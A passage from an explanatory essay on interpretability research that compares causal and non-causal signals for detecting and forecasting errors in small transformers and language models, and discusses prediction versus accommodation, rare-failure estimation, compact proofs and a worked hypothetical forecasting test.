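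3. Run the model on this other question, but overwrite its lower-bound variable with the saved one. Both conditions should now hold, so the answer should change to yes.
4. Repeat this with other questions whose answers are already known to be correct.

The score is the share of these runs that give the expected answer:

score = runs with the expected answer / all patched runs

A low score suggests that the model didn't compute the variable in its usual way, so its original answer is less trustworthy. Using many different questions matters because the saved activation should have the same effect whatever else is in the prompt. (In another version of the method, the score depends on the probability of the expected words and not on a count of answers.)

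The method may miss some errors because, for some tasks, it takes the expected value of the variable from the model's own answer. If the model cleanly computes the wrong value and answers accordingly, the patched runs will reproduce the mistake, and the answer will look trustworthy. The method is better at detecting cases where the model departs from its usual procedure.

Value probing is cheaper, because it needs no patched runs once researchers have located the variable:

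1. Collect the activations that hold the variable on questions the model has answered correctly.
2. Train a linear classifier to read the variable's value from them.
3. Apply the classifier to the activation from the new question.
4. Use the probability of the most likely value as the score.

If the activation lies near the boundary between "yes" and "no", the score is low. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which can be scarce when a model is usually right.

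### What the causal signals added

Huang and colleagues tested the methods mainly on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, using five tasks: the price task, the name task, naming a city's country, multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction to show no knowledge of Harry Potter. They made the inputs unfamiliar by changing details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the language of the names or the wording of the question. They chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy.

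On these inputs, counterfactual simulation was the best method in 8 of 10 settings and produced the 13.84% average improvement in AUC-ROC over earlier baselines. Value probing was usually worse. The price task shows how misleading familiar data can be when choosing a method:

| Method | AUC-ROC, familiar questions | AUC-ROC, different currency symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Error-detecting probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
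| The same kind of probe on the causal variables | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The two probes, classifiers trained on examples of right and wrong answers, did best on familiar questions and worst after the currency changed.

The model's confidence in its answers was also a less stable predictor than counterfactual simulation. In the task about cities, the prompt included two example cities from one country. With examples from Vietnam, both methods reached an AUC-ROC of about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, which made the model much less accurate, the AUC-ROC of the best confidence score fell to 0.74, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

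The 13.84% doesn't isolate the value of causal information, because counterfactual simulation differs from the baselines both in which activations it uses and in how it uses them. Comparing the same kind of probe at two locations tests the choice of activations alone. In the exam and Harry Potter tasks, the causal variable was at the last token of the prompt, so the choice made almost no difference. In the six settings from the other three tasks, moving the probe from the last token to the causal variables raised the average AUC-ROC from 0.70 to 0.81 (calculated from the published results).

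Causal signals are not always the better predictors, however. When Huang and colleagues reworded the name task, a probe on activations outside the causal variable scored 0.749, while one on the causal variable scored only 0.665. They also found that some parts of early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes those variables easily even when it goes on to answer incorrectly.

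### Why the two studies don't contradict each other

Li and colleagues make one forecast per model from familiar strings alone, while Huang and colleagues run the model on each question before judging its answer. Huang and colleagues check whether the mechanism they found on familiar inputs also operates on a new one, so they don't have to assume that it does. Anyone forecasting from familiar data has to assume this, and the ablation results for the bracket models show how often the assumption can fail. The success of counterfactual simulation is therefore good evidence that causal signals help to monitor a model, but it doesn't show whether they would help to forecast its errors.

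The Circuit Alignment Score, which Banerjee and colleagues used to rank 48 image classifiers, falls between the two approaches. It begins with circuits but then uses their similarity as a marker, much as a doctor would use cholesterol. For each type of object, the researchers extract a circuit from each style of picture, such as photographs or cartoons, and calculate:

score = average similarity of circuits for the same object − average similarity of circuits for different objects

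A classifier scores well if it uses a similar circuit to recognise dogs in every style but a different one for horses. Ranking classifiers by this score gives a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on unfamiliar styles, compared with 0.73 when ranking them by accuracy on familiar styles. Similarity between the circuits for two objects can also suggest that a classifier may confuse them. Banerjee and colleagues warn that a high score is not evidence that any single prediction is correct.

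Their guarantee that the ranking will converge on the true one assumes monotonicity, meaning that a classifier with higher average accuracy across styles must also have a higher score. They prove a related result only for the limiting case of perfect accuracy and otherwise rely on the correlations they observed. With a correlation of 0.88, some classifiers are ranked in the wrong order, either because the assumption fails for them or because a score estimated from only a few styles is noisy.

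### An experiment that would decide

To settle the question, researchers would have to compare causal and non-causal signals on the same forecasting problem. They could do this with bracket or question models:

1. Train a first group of models that perform equally well on familiar data and differ on new inputs.
2. Using only familiar data, measure many internal signals in each model and the effect of ablating each one.
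3. Make two sets of signals, one with clear causal effects and one without, that predict the first group's behaviour on new inputs equally well.
4. Train a second group with different settings. Before running these models on any new inputs, record a forecast for each model from each set of signals.
5. Test the forecasts on several kinds of new input, including some that played no part in choosing the signals.

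Without the matching in the third step, one set might do better simply because it contained better predictors. If the causal signals kept their accuracy in the second group and the others lost theirs, this would support Joshi and colleagues. If both sets did equally well, an explanation wouldn't have to be causally correct to predict behaviour, at least in small models. Existing evidence is mixed. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), a study of features in language models, reports that some features detected a concept robustly even though their causal effects were brittle. It also found that monitors that separated familiar examples perfectly gave more false alarms as the data changed.

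The first set of signals might be almost empty. In the bracket models, flattening every head's attention hardly changed results on familiar strings, and in the question models, ablating the predictive heads didn't change results on familiar sentences at all. Researchers could find more causal effects by ablating on unfamiliar inputs, but that would mean running the models on the inputs whose results they want to predict.

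## Is predicting failures a stronger test than faithfulness?

Predicting a model's errors is harder than matching its behaviour on familiar inputs. A perfect 2-SAT solver, for example, would match the 2-SAT transformer on nearly every formula but predict none of its errors.

Although forecasting failures is a harder test, it is the stronger one only if its design deals with two problems. When the failures are easy to guess, even a poor explanation can pass. A good explanation can also fail because of parts of the model outside its scope.

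### The case for forecasting

Lee and colleagues call prediction "the strongest form of evaluation". A forecast based on a model's mechanism can turn out to be wrong, whereas ordinary evaluation only summarises how the model has already performed.

Their example is an imaginary model that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man, every man is a doctor, and one neuron determines whether the output is masculine. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would make the model biased, or to men, which would not. Both descriptions fit every training sentence, so repeating the experiment on similar sentences would not distinguish them. They predict different outputs for a doctor who is a woman, and at most one of those predictions can be right.

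Forecasts like these are easier to refute than a claim of faithfulness, because a forecast that a model will get 1111 wrong is either true or false. There is no agreed score at which a circuit stops being faithful, and a circuit's score depends on the metric and the kind of ablation.

Researchers also can't adjust a forecast to fit the results if they fix it before running the test. But they could get much of the same protection by freezing a circuit and then measuring its faithfulness on new prompts. This protection is therefore a reason to fix any explanation in advance, but only partly a reason to test it on errors.

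The best argument for using errors is that correct answers reveal little about the mechanism. Every procedure that solves the task gives the same correct answers, but flawed procedures usually differ in where they fail and which wrong answers they give. For example, circuits for the name task matched almost all of the model's correct answers but few of its errors.

Lee and colleagues argue for this standard but don't test any forecasts. They rate four families of interpretability method and find that none is at once falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate attention negatively on all three counts. This seems too harsh on prediction, because attention patterns helped to forecast which rule the bracket and question models would follow.

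### Does it matter which came first?

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether a theory gains more support from predicting a fact than from accommodating it. Under the definitions in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025), a hypothesis accommodates data if someone designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to.

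The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century. William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result must be true, because it can't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes should impress only the "ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later argued that proposing a hypothesis before seeing the data adds no support by itself. He thought people who do so usually have some other reason to believe the hypothesis, and that reason provides the extra support.

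Facts used to build a theory can still support it, although the most extreme view denies this. Colin Howson gave a counterexample to that view. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, returning each one before drawing the next, and finds that 30% are black. The draws support the hypothesis that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black, and support it well, even though the hypothesis was based on them. Similarly, a measured failure rate is good evidence of a model's true failure rate. An after-the-fact explanation of why the model fails has much less support, because researchers can usually choose among many possible patterns, whereas the only unknown in the urn example is the proportion of black tickets.

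A thought experiment by Patrick Maher helps explain why prediction still seems better. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and adds that the next flip will be heads. Another person names the same 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Both now hold the same theory, supported by the same 99 results. But most people would trust the second person more about the last flip, because getting 99 flips right by luck is so unlikely that this person probably has a reliable method.

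According to Dellsén, most philosophers now favour weak predictivism, the view that successful prediction has no special value of its own but is a sign of some other merit, such as a reliable method. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which means fitting accidental features of the data. Overfitting is a serious risk with circuits, because someone with fifty wrong answers and a diagram of several attention heads can probably find a story that connects them.

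If the worry is overfitting, when researchers found the errors matters less than whether they used them to build the explanation. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein's general theory of relativity, but many philosophers count it as a prediction of the theory because Einstein didn't use it to construct the theory. By this standard, the three-digit adder's errors come close to counting as predicted, since they fit a circuit that the researchers worked out without using them.

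Nobody can easily check what researchers had in mind. According to the encyclopedia, a theorist who already knows a result may unconsciously tailor a theory to it. A dated forecast avoids this problem because people can't tailor an explanation to results that don't yet exist.

Dellsén points out that when a hypothesis comes after the data, the scientist can't have manipulated the data to support it. This advantage matters less for small transformers, since anyone with the weights and test inputs can rerun the model. It would be easier to misdate an explanation than to manipulate the data, or to make twenty forecasts and publish only the three that came true.

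### Different circuits, same forecasts

A successful forecast may not show which circuit the model uses. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied this problem in networks small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. They tried two strategies: finding a circuit and then interpreting it, or starting with an algorithm and then looking for it in the activations. With either strategy, more than one explanation met the usual criteria.

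*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the fourth post in a LessWrong series, examines the problem in a tiny network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several of the network's subcircuits get all four possible inputs right. Two of them, numbers 34 and 44, couldn't be told apart by their outputs even when the inputs were noisy or much larger than in training, such as (0, 10) instead of (0, 1).

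The fourth post compares the subcircuits by swapping activations between runs. Several get perfect scores on the measures that treat the subcircuit in isolation. Subcircuit 34 beats the others only on the measures of the causal effect of the rest of the network. Even on those measures, versions of subcircuit 34 with the same neurons but different connections remain tied.

This limits what a successful forecast can prove, but it doesn't prevent anyone from making one. Two subcircuits that give the same answer to every input lead to the same forecasts, so a forecast's success supports only the answers they share. It doesn't show which components produce those answers, or which algorithm, since different algorithms can give the same answer to every input. Someone who wants to edit the model would need to know at least the components. Faithfulness scores that compare only outputs have the same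 limitation.

If the subcircuits give different outputs on some inputs, a forecast can help to distinguish them, but which one does best may depend on the inputs tested. When the series' XOR network was trained without noise, one subcircuit did better on noisy inputs and another on larger inputs. A forecasting test therefore has to specify the inputs it covers.

Having several candidate circuits also makes it easier to cheat unintentionally. If ten equally faithful circuits imply different failures, one of them may well match whatever the model does. Researchers who can't choose between them could submit all ten and report the average score, but they shouldn't choose one after seeing the results. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats the method for finding circuits as a statistical estimator, and the differences between the circuits it finds as variance.

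### Guessing from the task alone

Someone who knows only the task can often guess which inputs will be hard, such as binary numbers made entirely of ones or inputs that cause carry cascades. If that guess predicts failures as well as the circuit does, the circuit-based prediction is little evidence that the researchers understood the model.

The philosopher Alan Musgrave proposed that a consequence of a theory is a novel prediction only if the best available rival doesn't also imply it. Mercury's orbit counts as a novel prediction of Einstein's theory under this definition because it didn't follow straightforwardly from Newton's mechanics. For a prediction made from a circuit, the rival is a person who knows the task and has seen the model's answers to familiar inputs but hasn't looked inside the model.

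The most useful test inputs are therefore those for which the circuit and this rival give different predictions. For example, when the one-layer adder computes 7777 + 7777, all four columns produce a carry, while in 445 + 555 only three do. Someone who judged difficulty by the number of carries would expect the first sum to be harder. According to the pseudocode, the model gets the first sum right because each column sums to more than ten and so carries without any help, but it gets the second wrong because the carry has to pass through two columns that sum to nine.

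A baseline for predicting addition errors would do much better if it checked for columns that sum to nine than if it only counted carries. Beating a weak baseline is easy, so researchers should describe the baseline as carefully as the circuit. They could ask someone outside the project to write the baseline.

### When another component takes over

A circuit can be correct on the inputs it describes and still lead to a false forecast elsewhere, because some other part of the model supplies the answer. This seems to happen in the small transformers that Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied. These models add two numbers and start again from zero after 58, like a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had worked out what they called the pizza algorithm, which represents the numbers as angles and gives each possible answer *c* this score:

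score = |cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c))

Here *a* and *b* are the inputs and *k* is one of a few frequencies the model uses. The second factor is largest for the correct answer. The first factor doesn't depend on *c*, but it falls to zero as k(a − b) approaches π. That frequency then provides no information to separate the correct answer from the others.

Someone who had only this formula would expect the model to be weakest on such pairs. Yip and colleagues found that the model compensates by using secondary frequencies, each twice one of the main ones. The formula describes the main mechanism well but omits these secondary frequencies.

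The objection is reasonable, but it could excuse any failed forecast, because researchers could always claim that an unknown component had compensated. Karl Popper called a hypothesis ad hoc if it is introduced to explain a particular difficulty and can't be tested independently. A claim about a backup component can avoid this problem if it names the component. Ablating that component should then produce the predicted errors, with the predicted wrong answers, and leave the answers to most other inputs unchanged. Without the last condition, the test would prove little, because ablating almost any important component causes errors.

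Researchers can also state the circuit's scope beforehand and score forecasts inside and outside it separately. A wrong forecast outside the scope doesn't refute the circuit, but it shows that the circuit isn't enough to predict the model there. A user who wants to know which answers to trust needs a forecast for the whole model.

### When failures are rare

If a model fails on one random input in 10,000, a test on 10,000 inputs will contain about one failure. Either predicting or missing that failure could be due to chance.

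A forecast that names a class of inputs partly solves this problem, because researchers can generate as many examples from the class as they like. For example, long carry cascades are rare in random sums, but researchers can easily construct them and measure how often the model fails on them. It is still hard to find out how many failures the forecast missed. If researchers try 3,000 random inputs from outside the class and see no failures, they can be about 95% confident only that the failure rate there is below 0.1%. If the model's overall failure rate is also around 0.1%, most of its failures could still lie outside the class.

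Many similar hits can also look like stronger evidence than they are. If a model fails on every all-ones number from 18 to 41 bits, the 24 hits probably all have the same cause. Hits in several unrelated classes, or in models trained from new random seeds, are better evidence.

For very small models, researchers can sometimes calculate the rate of rare failures from the weights. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny models from the Alignment Research Center, includes a recurrent network with only 10 parameters. (A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and has no attention.) It receives two numbers and has to find the second-largest, which in this case means the smaller. When the numbers are close together, its output depends on the difference between them, except that it weights one slightly more than the other. The two weights agree to within about one part in 2,048. The network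 therefore makes mistakes only when the numbers are nearly equal, and its error rate should be about:

1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000

This is very close to the measured rate. Researchers would have needed tens of thousands of random tests to estimate it as precisely. The calculation shows where the failures are and how common they are, although the post doesn't present it as a forecast made before the measurement. The post also warns that an estimate for a single model could be close by chance, so a method should be accurate across many random seeds.

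The approach quickly becomes difficult as models grow. ARC's researchers think they more or less understand a model with 32 parameters, but they haven't estimated the accuracy of one with 432 as efficiently as random testing does. *Competing with sampling* describes doing better than random testing as the goal of ARC's research. ARC has since made progress with wide networks with random weights (*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*), but a trained model has structure that a random one lacks.

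### Proofs that cover every input

A different standard is to use an explanation of a model to prove, without sampling, that its accuracy is at least some figure over all inputs in a fixed set. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for 151 transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers. The models have one layer, one attention head and no MLP, and the numbers run from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. On average, the models get 99.92% of them right.

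The mechanism is simple. The head pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to into the output. One of the proofs uses this structure as follows:

1. Separate the calculation that decides where to attend from the one that copies the number.
2. Consider only simple sequences, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other.
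3. Check whether the model gets these right even with the numbers in the least favourable order.
4. Use a mathematical property of attention to show that if the model is right on all the simple sequences one can make from an input's numbers, keeping the same largest and last number, it is right on that input.
5. Count every other input as an error.

The result is a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy on average. It takes about 2²⁵ calculations, while running the model on every input takes 2⁴⁷, roughly four million times as many. Proofs that relied more heavily on the explanation needed even fewer calculations, but the best of them guaranteed only about 70% accuracy, and some cruder versions guaranteed almost nothing.

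Gross and colleagues describe such a proof as a pessimal ablation because it has to assume that the unexplained parts of the model take the most harmful values possible, whereas a mean ablation uses average values, which may happen to suit the circuit. A false explanation therefore can't make the proof's guarantee false, only too low to be useful. For the same type of proof, guarantees tended to be higher for models that fitted the explanation more closely.

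Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare rival explanations. Their networks have one hidden layer and learn to combine shuffles. Given two ways of rearranging five objects, the network has to work out the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, and so 14,400 possible inputs. The proof builds an idealised copy of the network that follows the explanation exactly, and then certifies an input if:

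margin of the idealised network > largest possible effect of its differences from the real one

The margin is how far the correct answer leads the nearest wrong one. If the differences are too small to erase this lead, the real network must also be right.

Wu and colleagues used their own explanation to prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to run every input. An earlier explanation guaranteed no accuracy above 0% for any network. Other researchers had tested that earlier explanation by altering the networks' activations and had found no evidence against it. But Wu and colleagues got broadly similar results when they made the same changes to a network that they knew the explanation didn't fit.

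The new proofs also failed completely for about half of the networks. Wu and colleagues examined these networks and found that many did not work the way the explanation described, which high accuracy alone would not have revealed. Still, they caution that a failed proof is not strong evidence against an explanation, because the researchers may have translated it into a proof poorly.

Unlike forecasts, proofs account for every rare input in the set, and they can test the explanation of a model that never fails. Predicting failures is of no use for the two-layer adders that got a million sums right. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also points out that a compact proof measures both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation, since a simpler explanation leaves fewer cases to check.

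But a proof of this kind is a poor guide to which inputs will fail. Every real error must be among the inputs it can't certify, so treating those inputs as predicted failures would catch every error but also raise many false alarms. In the transformers that find the largest number, the 95.3% proof leaves 4.7% of inputs uncertified on average, while the models fail on only 0.08%, so fewer than 2% of the uncertified inputs are real errors.

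A guarantee also covers only the inputs it was proved for. A proof about inputs of four numbers implies nothing about inputs of five, whereas a forecast can be about inputs of any length. Proofs have so far worked only for very small models, partly because small unexplained errors can add up to far more in the worst case than they do in practice. Yip and colleagues extended the approach to an MLP, calculating limits on its error for all inputs without trying each one, but their model still had only one layer and 59 possible numbers.

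### What a fair test needs

The objections suggest how to design a forecasting test:

- Researchers freeze one explanation and publish it with a date. It should be precise enough for two people to derive the same forecasts from it, and a short program would be best.
- They name the classes of input that the explanation covers, including some on which it predicts success. Otherwise, a forecast of failure everywhere could not be wrong about anything except its false alarms.
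- Someone who knows only the task and the model's behaviour on familiar inputs makes a rival forecast, also with a date.
- The test includes inputs on which the two forecasts differ, a random sample of all other inputs and, if possible, models trained from new seeds.
- Researchers publish every forecast, including the ones that failed.

Lee and colleagues add a useful requirement for forecasts based on the geometry of a model's activations. Two different internal changes can lead to the same failures, so the forecast should also predict a quantity that would distinguish them. For a circuit, this quantity can often be the exact wrong answer.

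Three scores then measure different kinds of success:

precision = predicted failures that occur / all predicted failures

recall = predicted failures that occur / all failures

exact-answer score = predicted failures with the predicted wrong answer / predicted failures that occur

A forecast has low precision if it raises many false alarms and low recall if it misses many failures. For the written algorithm, recall multiplied by the exact-answer score equals error agreement, which is the share of all the model's errors that the algorithm reproduces exactly.

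### An invented test

Suppose a transformer counts the letter *a* in strings of 40 letters. Researchers conclude that one head counts the *a*'s in the first half, another counts those in the second half, neither can count above nine, and an MLP adds the two counts. They predict that the model will fail whenever either half contains ten or more *a*'s. For a string with 11 in the first half and 1 in the second, they predict that it will answer 9 + 1 = 10 instead of 12.

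The rival forecaster hasn't seen the circuit but knows that the model does worse as the total rises. This person predicts failure on strings with more than twelve *a*'s, and expects the answer to be one too low, which is the model's most common mistake on familiar strings. The test uses 1,000 new strings:

| Kind of string | Example (first half + second half) | Circuit forecast | Baseline forecast | Strings | Failures |
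|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten or more in one half, total up to 12 | 11 + 1 | Fail | Succeed | 100 | 90 |
| Ten or more in at least one half, total above 12 | 11 + 5 | Fail | Fail | 100 | 90 |
| Nine or fewer in each half, total above 12 | 8 + 7 | Succeed | Fail | 300 | 110 |
| Nine or fewer in each half, total up to 12 | 4 + 3 | Succeed | Succeed | 500 | 10 |

The model fails on 300 strings. The circuit forecast predicts 200 failures, of which 180 occur, and it correctly predicts the model's exact wrong answer for 144 of those. The baseline predicts 400 failures, of which 200 occur, and it correctly predicts the exact wrong answer for 40.

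| | Circuit | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 180/200 = 90% | 200/400 = 50% |
| Recall | 180/300 = 60% | 200/300 = 67% |
| Exact-answer score | 144/180 = 80% | 40/200 = 20% |
| Error agreement | 144/300 = 48% | 40/300 = 13% |

The circuit forecast has clearly higher precision than the baseline but lower recall. The first row of the test is the best evidence for the circuit forecast. Those strings look fairly easy, but the model fails on 90% of them, and only the circuit forecast predicted this. The third row is evidence against it, because the written algorithm gets these strings right but the model fails on more than a third of them. The model must have some other weakness that the researchers missed. A single accuracy figure would have hidden all of this. The baseline is correct on 700 of the 1,000 strings, the same number as if it had always predicted success.

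The recall figures also depend on how many strings of each kind the researchers chose. In random text, almost every string would belong to the last row. Suppose a natural sample of 100,000 strings has 100 from each of the first two rows, 300 from the third and 99,500 from the last. If the failure rate in each row stays the same, the last row produces 1,990 of the 2,280 failures. Precision is unchanged, but recall falls to 8% for the circuit and 9% for the baseline, so neither accounts for most of the errors an ordinary user would see.

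The researchers might now find a flaw in the model that explains the third row. Their new explanation would fit all the results in the table, but they would have to test its predictions on new strings, and preferably on a newly trained model, before counting any as successes.
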